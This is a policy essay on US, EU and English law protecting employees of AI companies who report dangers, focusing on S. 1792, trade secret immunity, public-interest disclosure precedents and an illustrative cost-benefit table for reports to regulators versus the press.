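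The company might also argue that its chatbot falls under S. 1792's exclusion for a "common commercial product within which artificial intelligence is embedded", such as a word processor. This argument is weak because the AI is the main thing a chatbot company sells, and another part of the bill's definition covers machine learning techniques in general. The Great American AI Act draft drops the exclusion, but the researcher would again have to rely on the cross-reference unless he suspected a violation of federal law. He might suspect one if the company had advertised the chatbot as safe for vulnerable people, because federal consumer law prohibits deceptive claims.

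He has less reason than the tester to worry about trade secrets, because the number of people harmed and the company's response would not help a rival build a model. But privacy law may restrict sharing the users' conversations, so a report with totals and a description of the pattern would be safer than a folder of transcripts, at least until an agency asks for them.

### Is revealing a trade secret a "lawful act"?

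S. 1792 protects an employee from retaliation only for a "lawful act" of providing information. The Great American AI Act draft uses the same words, and neither text defines them. S. 1792's protection for reporting dangers that break no law could therefore depend on the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA), which does not protect such reports. This is an inference from reading the bill and the DTSA together, and no court has ruled on it because S. 1792 is not law.

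Suppose the tester sends a federal agency the detail of the model's design, and her employer dismisses her. The company could argue as follows:

1. She learned the secret under a duty of confidentiality and disclosed it without permission, which is misappropriation unless an exception applies.
2. The DTSA immunity covers reports of a suspected violation of law, and she suspects none.
3. Her disclosure was therefore unlawful, so S. 1792 does not protect her from dismissal.

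She probably could not claim the DTSA immunity by arguing that she had reported an "AI violation". The bill defines that term to include a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, but the definition applies only within the bill, which forbids retaliation against people who report the failure and does not forbid the failure itself. A company that ignored such a danger would therefore have committed an "AI violation" without breaking any law.

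She could also argue from the bill's purpose. Congress would have chosen to protect warnings about dangers that break no law, and most useful evidence of such dangers is confidential, so it would make little sense to withdraw that protection because the evidence was secret. This argument works well against an NDA that covers everything she knows. It is weaker for trade secrets, because she could still make many useful, protected reports without disclosing any. For example, she could send the test scores without the design details.

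The tester's best argument may be that "lawful" in S. 1792 means "not criminal". The federal crime of stealing trade secrets requires an intent to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner. She wants to warn the government, and nobody would profit from that. If "lawful" excludes only crimes, the bill would protect her even if the company could bring a civil claim. But people also call misappropriation unlawful when it leads only to a civil lawsuit, and the bill doesn't rule out that meaning.

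The phrase "lawful act" in S. 1792 may have come from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which also protects a "lawful act" of providing information. The phrase causes fewer problems there because the employee is reporting suspected fraud or another violation, so the DTSA immunity can cover the secret. S. 1792 also covers dangers that break no law, and its drafters may not have noticed that the phrase would then exclude more people.

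Neither side has a decisive argument, so a careful lawyer would probably advise the tester to leave the design detail out of her first report and send only the scores. Otherwise, the company could say that it dismissed her for disclosing the secret and would have done so even if she had never mentioned the scores. It would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, because S. 1792 uses the burdens of proof from the whistleblower law for airline workers.

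Even if a judge decided that an employee's disclosure was lawful under S. 1792, the bill would protect her from retaliation but not give her immunity. It forbids employers from discriminating in the terms of employment or "post-employment". She might persuade a judge that a lawsuit over a protected report is retaliation, but the bill does not say that a trade secret claim must fail.

Congress could fix this with one sentence stating that a report protected by S. 1792 counts as a report of a suspected violation of law for DTSA immunity. The immunity's other conditions would still apply, so the employee would have to make the disclosure in confidence to an official or a lawyer. That would also give employers a confidentiality safeguard, since the bill does not currently require an employee to mark a secret as confidential or use a secure channel.

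### Reports to and by outside evaluators

None of the four texts lists outside evaluators among the people to whom an employee may report a danger. If the tester took her results to METR, SB 53 would not protect her, because it covers only reports to officials and certain people inside the company. New York's list of permitted recipients contains supervisors and public bodies. Bullock and Arnold conclude that S. 1792 would not protect disclosures to the media or watchdog groups.

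S. 1792 may protect some reports to evaluators whom the company has hired. It covers a report to an individual "working for the employer" who the employee reasonably believes has authority to investigate the problem. An auditor on the company's payroll might fit that description. METR staff embedded in a developer might fit it too, but the company could argue that an independent evaluator does not work for it. An employee who relied on this reading would be taking a considerable risk.

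The Great American AI Act draft would require large developers to hire licensed auditors and show them unredacted material. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Attorney General within seven days. Oddly, the whistleblower section does not list these auditors as recipients of protected disclosures. If an employee told an auditor which file to open, her protection would depend on whether the auditor counted as working for her employer.

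Evaluators may also want to report dangers they discover themselves. SB 53 protects only employees. S. 1792 covers independent contractors but defines an employer as someone who pays the person for their work. So a METR researcher whom the developer does not pay would probably have no protection against the developer, which could cut off their access after an unwelcome report. Sayidali and colleagues regard this as one of the bills' three main gaps.

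S. 1792 already covers independent contractors, although the defence-bill version is credited with extending protection to contractors. The defence-bill version would improve on that coverage only if it protected people whom the developer does not pay directly.

### What whistleblower advocates would change

In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) propose amendments to S. 1792 on behalf of the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, a think tank. They want Congress to pass the bill and think it already meets most of the standards for a good whistleblower law.

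They first propose deleting the words about a failure to respond appropriately. They argue that the phrase has no precedent in federal whistleblower law and requires the employee to establish both a danger and an inadequate response. It also lets the company defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic. A company could answer that an employee has no reason to go to the government about a problem her employer is already fixing. That is a fair reason to encourage internal reports first, as New York does, but her protection should not depend on a later dispute about the quality of the fix.

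Gitau and colleagues would also bar employers from impeding a protected disclosure, following the SEC's rule against agreements that discourage reports. The ban would cover any confidentiality or nondisparagement agreement that an employee "could reasonably" understand as restricting her. This would make the federal bill similar to SB 53 but stricter in one respect, because a vague contract could break the law even if a judge would have read it narrowly.

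Other amendments deal with the particular ways in which an AI company can put pressure on people:

- Evaluators would have protection if a developer had given them access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.
- Double back pay would expressly include equity, which can make up about half of an engineer's pay at a leading developer.
- An employer that withdrew its support for a worker's visa because of a protected report would be retaliating.
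- The law would presume retaliation if the company punished an employee within 90 days of a protected report, although the company could rebut this.
- A company that retaliated could face a civil penalty of up to 1% of its worldwide annual revenue for each violation.

A maximum penalty of 1% of revenue would be $500 million for a developer with revenue of $50 billion. S. 1792 currently requires a company to compensate the employee but imposes no separate fine, so a very rich company could treat retaliation as an expense it can afford. The 1% penalty would change that, but it could also lead companies to settle weak claims to avoid the risk.

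The proposal on public disclosure conflicts most with the need for secrecy. It would protect an employee who went to the press if official channels had failed, if she reasonably believed they would be futile, or if she reasonably believed the danger was imminent and serious. Gitau and colleagues exclude classified information but make no similar exception for trade secrets or for instructions that could help someone misuse a model. In the biological-weapon case, the tester could meet the third condition without first contacting a regulator.

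The "lawful act" requirement might still prevent her from publishing the design detail, but an employee deciding what to give a journalist needs a clearer rule. The law could protect her for publicly stating that the model failed a safety test, but not for disclosing the prompts or the design detail. None of the proposed amendments addresses trade secret immunity, so even a strengthened S. 1792 would not solve that problem for confidential reports to the government.

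### What employers' lawyers object to

In *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law* (2025), Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, warns them that they may face complaints about biased algorithms, inadequate safeguards or "other subjective concerns". The firm also notes that the bill would override NDAs and arbitration agreements, and that companies would need to keep better records of internal complaints about AI.

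S. 1792 requires a reasonable belief, so a worker with only a vague fear would not qualify. The worry about subjective concerns still has some basis, because experts often disagree about whether a safeguard is good enough. If two competent engineers disagree about a real danger, the bill would protect whichever one told the government. The company could still explain to the agency why it thought that engineer was wrong.

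The objection to the bill's breadth is stronger. Fisher Phillips suggests that industry groups may want to comment on the bill's scope because it could cover every employer that uses AI tools. The text supports this reading, since the bill applies to any business engaged in commerce and to any federal violation committed during the "use" of AI. A bank could face a claim under an AI whistleblower law because an employee reported that its loan software broke a lending rule. That employee may deserve protection, but for reasons that have little to do with frontier models.

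Congress could narrow the bill to frontier developers, as California did, but the bill would then not cover companies that build products on other people's models. Such a company could sell a chatbot that worsens psychosis without having trained a model itself. A better compromise might be to keep the broad coverage for dangers to the public and limit the part about legal violations to laws that specifically concern AI.

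In mid-2025, when the bill was new, Bullock and Arnold saw no substantial pushback from industry, though they thought some might come. One possible reason is that the bill requires little of a company that does not plan to punish whistleblowers. Such a company would not have to change its models or delay a release, and it could still enforce its NDAs against employees who took secrets to a competitor.

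## Should secrecy give way only when a law has been broken?

If employees report to a regulator in confidence, the need for secrecy is a weak reason to protect only reports of lawbreaking. Whether a company has broken a law doesn't change how valuable its secrets are, and a practice that no legislature has banned yet can still be dangerous. Telling the press is much harder to justify, because publication ends secrecy permanently.

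### The argument for requiring a violation

The DTSA immunity and California's section 1102.5 both require an employee to suspect a violation of law. Someone could defend that requirement on grounds of secrecy as follows:

1. A company has no legitimate interest in hiding a crime.
2. It has a legitimate interest in keeping its lawful work secret.
3. Employees may misjudge how dangerous that work is, or use a warning as cover for taking secrets.
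4. So only a suspected violation of law should override secrecy.

Almost everyone would agree that a company has no legitimate interest in hiding a crime, but the secret an employee reveals is often not the crime itself. For example, the DTSA would protect an employee who has to reveal a trade secret to report underpaid contractors, even though the secret is lawful and still valuable. This protection makes sense only if enforcing the law is worth a small risk to a legitimate secret, and preventing a disaster could be worth the same risk. The argument for requiring a violation depends on the violation cancelling the company's interest in secrecy, but usually a violation only gives the public a reason to override that interest.

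A company has a real interest in keeping lawful work secret, but mainly from rivals, thieves and spies. Safety regulation in other industries already reflects this. Wilson and colleagues cite a US workplace rule for sites that handle highly hazardous chemicals. It requires employers to give trade secrets to the people who need them for tasks such as investigating an incident, even if no one suspects a crime. Employers may ask those people to sign confidentiality agreements.

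The law is also slow to catch up with new technology. Bullock and Arnold give the example of Napster, a music file-sharing service that started in 1999. Its legality was unclear at first, and by the time courts had decided, other sites were using slightly different technology. The Supreme Court did not settle the legal status of those sites until 2005. If employees may report only violations, officials will hear least about the newest dangers, because legislators have had the least time to consider them.

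A defender of the requirement could reply that it lets a company control its own risk. A company that obeys the law can expect its secrets to stay confidential, and can invest in research on that basis. If employees could also report dangers, that confidentiality would depend on their opinions. This is probably the best reason for the requirement, but the present rule doesn't give companies much certainty either. The DTSA protects reports of a suspected violation of any law, even if the suspicion turns out to be wrong, so even the most careful company could find that an employee had lawfully given its secrets to an official.

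Employees can misjudge danger, but they can also misjudge the law. A safety tester is more likely to be right about whether a model helps someone make a weapon than about whether her employer has committed securities fraud. Requiring a legal violation has the advantage of making her point to a rule that an official can check, though an official can also check a test result.

The worry about theft, like the worry about poaching, is a reason to limit who may receive a secret. A thief posing as a whistleblower could invent a suspected violation about as easily as a danger, so requiring a violation would do little to stop him. Wilson and colleagues found few examples of whistleblowers who harmed a company by publicly revealing its trade secrets. In the cases they found, the secret was part of the wrongdoing, as at Theranos, whose blood-testing technology did not work. Their evidence is limited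 because they support stronger protection and did not report a systematic count. Fear of lawsuits may also have kept some people from revealing secrets, so a more protective law could produce more cases.

### From fraud to faulty breath tests

English judges first allowed people to disclose confidential information about crime and fraud, then gradually widened the rule to cover dangers that involved no wrongdoing. They developed it in lawsuits for breach of confidence, which a company can bring against someone who reveals information they had a duty to keep secret.

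A 1981 Law Commission report recommending reforms to English law traces the rule to *Gartside v Outram* (1856). An employer sued to stop a former employee from revealing what he had learned at work. The employee alleged that the business was dishonest, and the judge ordered the employer to answer questions about the allegation. The judge wrote that "there is no confidence as to the disclosure of iniquity", meaning that an employer who tells someone about a fraud cannot hold them to silence.

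Not every breach of law was enough to override confidentiality, though. In *Weld-Blundell v Stephens*, a client sued his accountant, whose carelessness had let a libellous letter reach the people it defamed. The judges refused to excuse the accountant merely because the letter contained evidence of a civil wrong. In the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, Viscount Finlay added in 1920 that "danger to the State or public duty" might override an agent's duty to his client, so he thought disclosure might be justified even when no law had been broken.

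The Court of Appeal went further in *Initial Services Ltd v Putterill* (1967). A sales manager who had left a laundry company gave documents to a newspaper. He said they showed that the company was party to an unregistered price-fixing agreement and had misled customers by blaming a new tax for its price rises. The court let him argue at trial that the disclosure was in the public interest. Lord Denning wrote that this defence covered any misconduct that the public interest required someone to disclose, not only crime and fraud. He also thought the recipient should have a proper interest in the information. That would usually be the police for a crime or the registrar for a price-fixing agreement, but some misdeeds could justify going to the press.

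Denning soon relaxed the requirement of misconduct as well. In *Fraser v Evans*, he said iniquity was just one example of a good reason to break a confidence. In *Hubbard v Vosper*, a case about a book on Scientology, he thought the public interest might justify revealing the organisation's courses because they contained "such dangerous material".

*Lion Laboratories Ltd v Evans* (1985) is the case closest to the safety tester's situation. Lion made the Intoximeter, which police used to measure drivers' blood alcohol. Two former employees took four internal documents to the press, which suggested that the device had faults that could have led courts to convict a significant number of innocent drivers. Lion obtained an order blocking publication until trial, but the Court of Appeal lifted it.

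The judges accepted that the documents were confidential and that the employees had taken them unlawfully. Nobody had proved a wrongful conviction, and the judges did not find that Lion had done anything wrong. Lord Justice Griffiths nevertheless saw "no sensible reason" to limit the public-interest defence to cases of wrongdoing. He said that the company had behaved badly in most earlier cases, but that the public could also have a vital interest in information from a company that hadn't.

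An unreliable safeguard on an AI model is a similar problem. People depend on it, only insiders can see that it fails, and selling the product may be legal. The tester would also be asking for less than Lion's employees did, because she wants to tell a regulator rather than a newspaper. Lord Justice Stephenson said that telling a responsible body is sometimes better than telling the press, but he allowed publication in Lion's case because drivers' liberty was at stake.

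The ruling has limits as a precedent. It concerned an order before trial, so the court did not finally decide whether the employees were liable. The documents were mainly embarrassing because they showed the device was unreliable, and a court might have been less willing to let a newspaper print instructions for building it. English judges had been much stricter a few years earlier in *Schering Chemicals v Falkman*. They blocked a documentary about the drug Primodos because the drug's maker had hired one of the people behind the film for media training, even though the information he received was already public. Denning dissented, arguing that the public's interest in the drug's effects far outweighed the company's.

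Later judges have kept the balancing approach but stressed the value of confidentiality. New Law Journal's *Confidential information* (2007) reports a Court of Appeal ruling on a newspaper's disclosure of information about the Prince of Wales. The judges held that it was not enough for the information to be of public interest, and that breaching the duty of confidence had to be in the public interest. An employee who revealed an alarming test result would therefore have to justify revealing it to the particular person she told.

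### Exceptions in other trade secret laws

American law has a similar but weaker idea, the limited public-interest privilege that courts recognised before the DTSA. The *Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition*, an influential summary of US law on trade secrets and related subjects, says in comment c to section 40 that liability is unclear when someone discloses a secret without trying to profit from it. According to the comment, courts are likely to recognise a privilege to disclose information "relevant to public health or safety", which it lists separately from information about crimes and other legal wrongs. A former employee who published secrets to take revenge for being fired would still be liable.

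The tester fits this description well, but she would be unwise to rely on it. The comment is a prediction of what courts will do and does not bind them. It also predates the DTSA, so her employer could argue that Congress considered the question in 2016 and chose to protect only reports of suspected violations. The privilege is most likely to help her against a claim under state law.

The European Union adopted its Trade Secrets Directive in June 2016, a month after President Obama signed the DTSA, and set a different limit on secrecy. Article 5(b), in *Acquisition, use and disclosure of trade secrets*, requires courts to dismiss a claim against someone who revealed "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" to protect the general public interest. Since the article lists illegal activity separately, misconduct and wrongdoing presumably include some legal conduct. The European Commission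 gave whistleblowers little attention in its first draft, according to Abazi (2016), and the European Parliament pushed for better exceptions. German business groups complained in BDI's *Trade secrets* (2016) that the final directive protected informants too strongly.

A tester in Europe could argue that it is misconduct to release a model that managers know can help someone make a biological weapon. The argument is reasonable but uncertain, because her employer would reply that doing what the law allows is not misconduct. Article 5(b) is also narrower than the English ruling on breath tests, because an honest mistake may not count as wrongdoing. EUROPEUM's *the secrets of the trade secret directive* notes that the directive's preamble also requires the wrongdoing to be "directly relevant". An employee who revealed a model's design to prove that a report was two days late might not meet that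 requirement.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people from retaliation only for reporting breaches of law. It covers EU law in particular fields, and the EU's AI Act extends it to breaches of that act. Conduct that follows the letter of a rule but defeats its purpose can also count as a breach. If a report meets the directive's conditions, disclosing a trade secret in it is lawful, which avoids the problem with the "lawful act" wording in S. 1792.

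Requiring a breach also matters less in Europe because the AI Act requires more of developers. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks to the public. If the tester worked for such a company in Paris, she might reasonably suspect that releasing the model broke this rule. In California she could have the same evidence and no violation to report. But even a broad duty leaves out dangers that legislators didn't foresee or chose not to cover.

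Uganda's *Trade Secrets Protection Act* (2009) shows that a statute can cover dangers without protecting every disclosure. A person is not liable for revealing a trade secret if the public interest in the disclosure outweighs the interest in secrecy. That public interest can involve public health or safety, as well as crime, fraud or other unlawful conduct. The court must consider whether the person revealed more than the public interest justified. Under that rule, the tester could probably send a design detail to a safety agency if it helped to explain the danger, but she might be liable for publishing it in a newspaper.

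A judge applies any such balancing test only after the tester has decided whether to send her report, and she may not learn for two years whether she chose correctly. A rule that specified what kind of danger she could report, and to whom, would be easier for her to follow.

### A danger standard with a secure channel

The Institute for Law & AI proposes protecting an employee who believes in good faith that she is reporting a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no law has been broken. If developers fear for their trade secrets, the law could protect only reports made through a secure government channel, which the institute also proposes. The institute sees whistleblower law mainly as a cheap way for the government to gather information, and officials need to know about dangers that break no law to decide whether the law should change.

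Its proposal is mainly about retaliation. Wilson and colleagues would also change the DTSA to cover confidential reports to the government about a significant risk to public welfare. With both changes, the tester's employer could not lawfully fire her for the report or win a trade secret claim over it.

A developer could object that almost any frontier model poses some danger. If an employee only has to believe in the danger, one worried person could give the government nearly any of the company's technical secrets. The company could not predict which secrets employees would disclose or when.

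The words "substantial and specific" answer part of this objection. Bullock and Arnold expect them to exclude fears about highly speculative harms. An engineer who thinks AI in general may end badly would have nothing specific to report, but the tester has a named model and a set of dangerous answers. Sayidali and colleagues add that federal whistleblower law has used this standard for decades and courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak up. That experience comes from government employees, so it is less informative about commercial secrets, but it suggests that judges can apply the standard.

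The objection still has some force against reports that reveal more than they need to. Lawmakers could deal with that by protecting employees only when they disclose secrets they reasonably believe an official needs to understand the danger. This would cover the tester's design detail if it explained why the safeguards fail, but not a copy of the model's weights.

An exclusive channel creates a different problem, because the office might be slow, lack technical staff or ignore her. The company's secret would be protected, but the company could still release the model as planned.

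### When no adequate channel exists

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, but many of the risks that concerned them were not yet regulated. They added that companies had only weak obligations to share what they knew with governments, and none to share it with the public.

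The signatories asked AI companies for four commitments rather than a law, and two of these deal directly with confidential information. One would let employees raise concerns about risk with the public, the board, regulators or a suitable independent organisation, "so long as trade secrets and other intellectual property interests are appropriately protected". The other would commit companies not to retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed. Employees would be free to go to the public until an adequate anonymous process existed, after which they would use that process first.

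In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders, one of the signatories, defines trade secrets narrowly, as information about how a system works that another organisation could use to copy it. Much of what companies call confidential falls outside that definition, including internal discussions and safety systems that give no competitive advantage. He would let employees discuss such information publicly when it bears on a risk. As a last resort, he would let them reveal any confidential information related to the risk, apparently including trade secrets.

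He gives the example of an employee who reports a concern through an anonymous process that promises a response within 30 days. She hears nothing, so she talks to a reporter and reveals as little confidential information as she can. He would not defend an employee who ignored a working process and posted intellectual property online.

The main objection is that the employee judges for herself whether the process has failed. If she is impatient, or doesn't realize that a quiet investigation is under way, competitors and foreign governments will get the secret even though the process had not failed. Managers who fear press leaks may also share less with safety researchers.

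Supporters of the letter can answer that a company could largely avoid this by creating a process that works. If employees could never go public, a company would lose little by running a bad process, since it could ignore complaints and still enforce silence. The signatories also accepted that employees should not release confidential information unnecessarily.

This answer works well for most information about risk, but poorly for trade secrets. If every official ignores the tester, she has a strong reason to tell the public that the model failed a safety test, but much less reason to publish the details of its design. Saunders also suggests that an independent organisation could receive the confidential details and state publicly that a company was behaving irresponsibly on a particular issue, which would support a warning without publishing the evidence. US law would have to protect the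 employee's report to that organisation, which the DTSA immunity currently does not.

The letter also came before SB 53, which lets a tester in California report a catastrophic danger to the state's Attorney General, so she can no longer say she has nowhere to go. Whether that channel is adequate depends on how quickly the office responds and whether it has, or can hire, people who understand her results.

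### Weighing a report with numbers

A rough calculation shows why the recipient matters so much. The numbers are invented, and real ones would be very hard to estimate.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the tester is right about the danger. If she is, the model will cause $10 billion of harm unless somebody intervenes. The design detail is worth $150 million to her employer and has a 1% chance of leaking from the regulator. The test scores are worth nothing to a rival. If she is wrong, a report to the regulator costs $20 million in staff time and a delayed release. A false alarm in the press costs $40 million, because customers and investors react too.

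| What she discloses | Chance of preventing the harm if she is right | Expected harm prevented | Expected loss of the secret | Expected cost of a false alarm | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores, to a regulator | 8% | $40 million | $0 | $19 million | $21 million |
| Scores and design detail, to a regulator | 10% | $50 million | $1.5 million | $19 million | $29.5 million |
| Scores, to the press | 10% | $50 million | $0 | $38 million | $12 million |
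| Scores and design detail, to the press | 15% | $75 million | $150 million | $38 million | −$113 million |

In the second row, for example, a 5% chance that she is right times a 10% chance of preventing the harm gives 0.5%, and 0.5% of $10 billion is $50 million. Including the design detail prevents another $10 million of expected harm and adds $1.5 million of expected loss, so it is worth including unless the chance of a leak is above about 1 in 15. That makes including it the best option when writing to a regulator, but it is the worst option when writing to a newspaper, because publication makes the loss certain.

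Because the possible harm is so large, sending the scores and the design detail to the regulator would do more good than harm on average, even if people in the tester's position were wrong 97 times out of 100. If the danger would cause only $100 million of harm, a 5% chance of being right would not justify the false alarms.

The answer also changes if the regulator ignores, say, nine reports out of ten. Ignored reports prevent no harm and lead to no expensive investigations, so the net benefit of sending the regulator the scores and the design detail falls to about $1.6 million. Giving the scores to the press is then better, which is roughly what the signatories of the 2024 letter argued.

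When the danger is catastrophic, the secret's commercial value hardly matters. If the possible harm were $1 trillion, publishing the design detail along with the scores would prevent another $2.5 billion of expected harm, at a cost of $150 million. But the detail might also help someone get past the model's safeguards. If publishing it raised the chance of an attack on that scale by half a percentage point, it would cause $5 billion of expected harm. The best reason to keep such a detail out of the newspapers is then the danger to the public rather than the company's profits.

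None of these calculations depends on whether releasing the model is legal. A violation could matter indirectly, for example if companies that break safety laws are also more likely to have dangerous models. But if an employee must reveal a $150 million training method to report that contractors are owed $1 million, the same 1% chance of a leak makes the expected loss $1.5 million, more than the contractors would recover. Her report may still be worthwhile, because enforcing employment law deters other companies from cheating their workers. The DTSA gives her immunity without requiring any such comparison.
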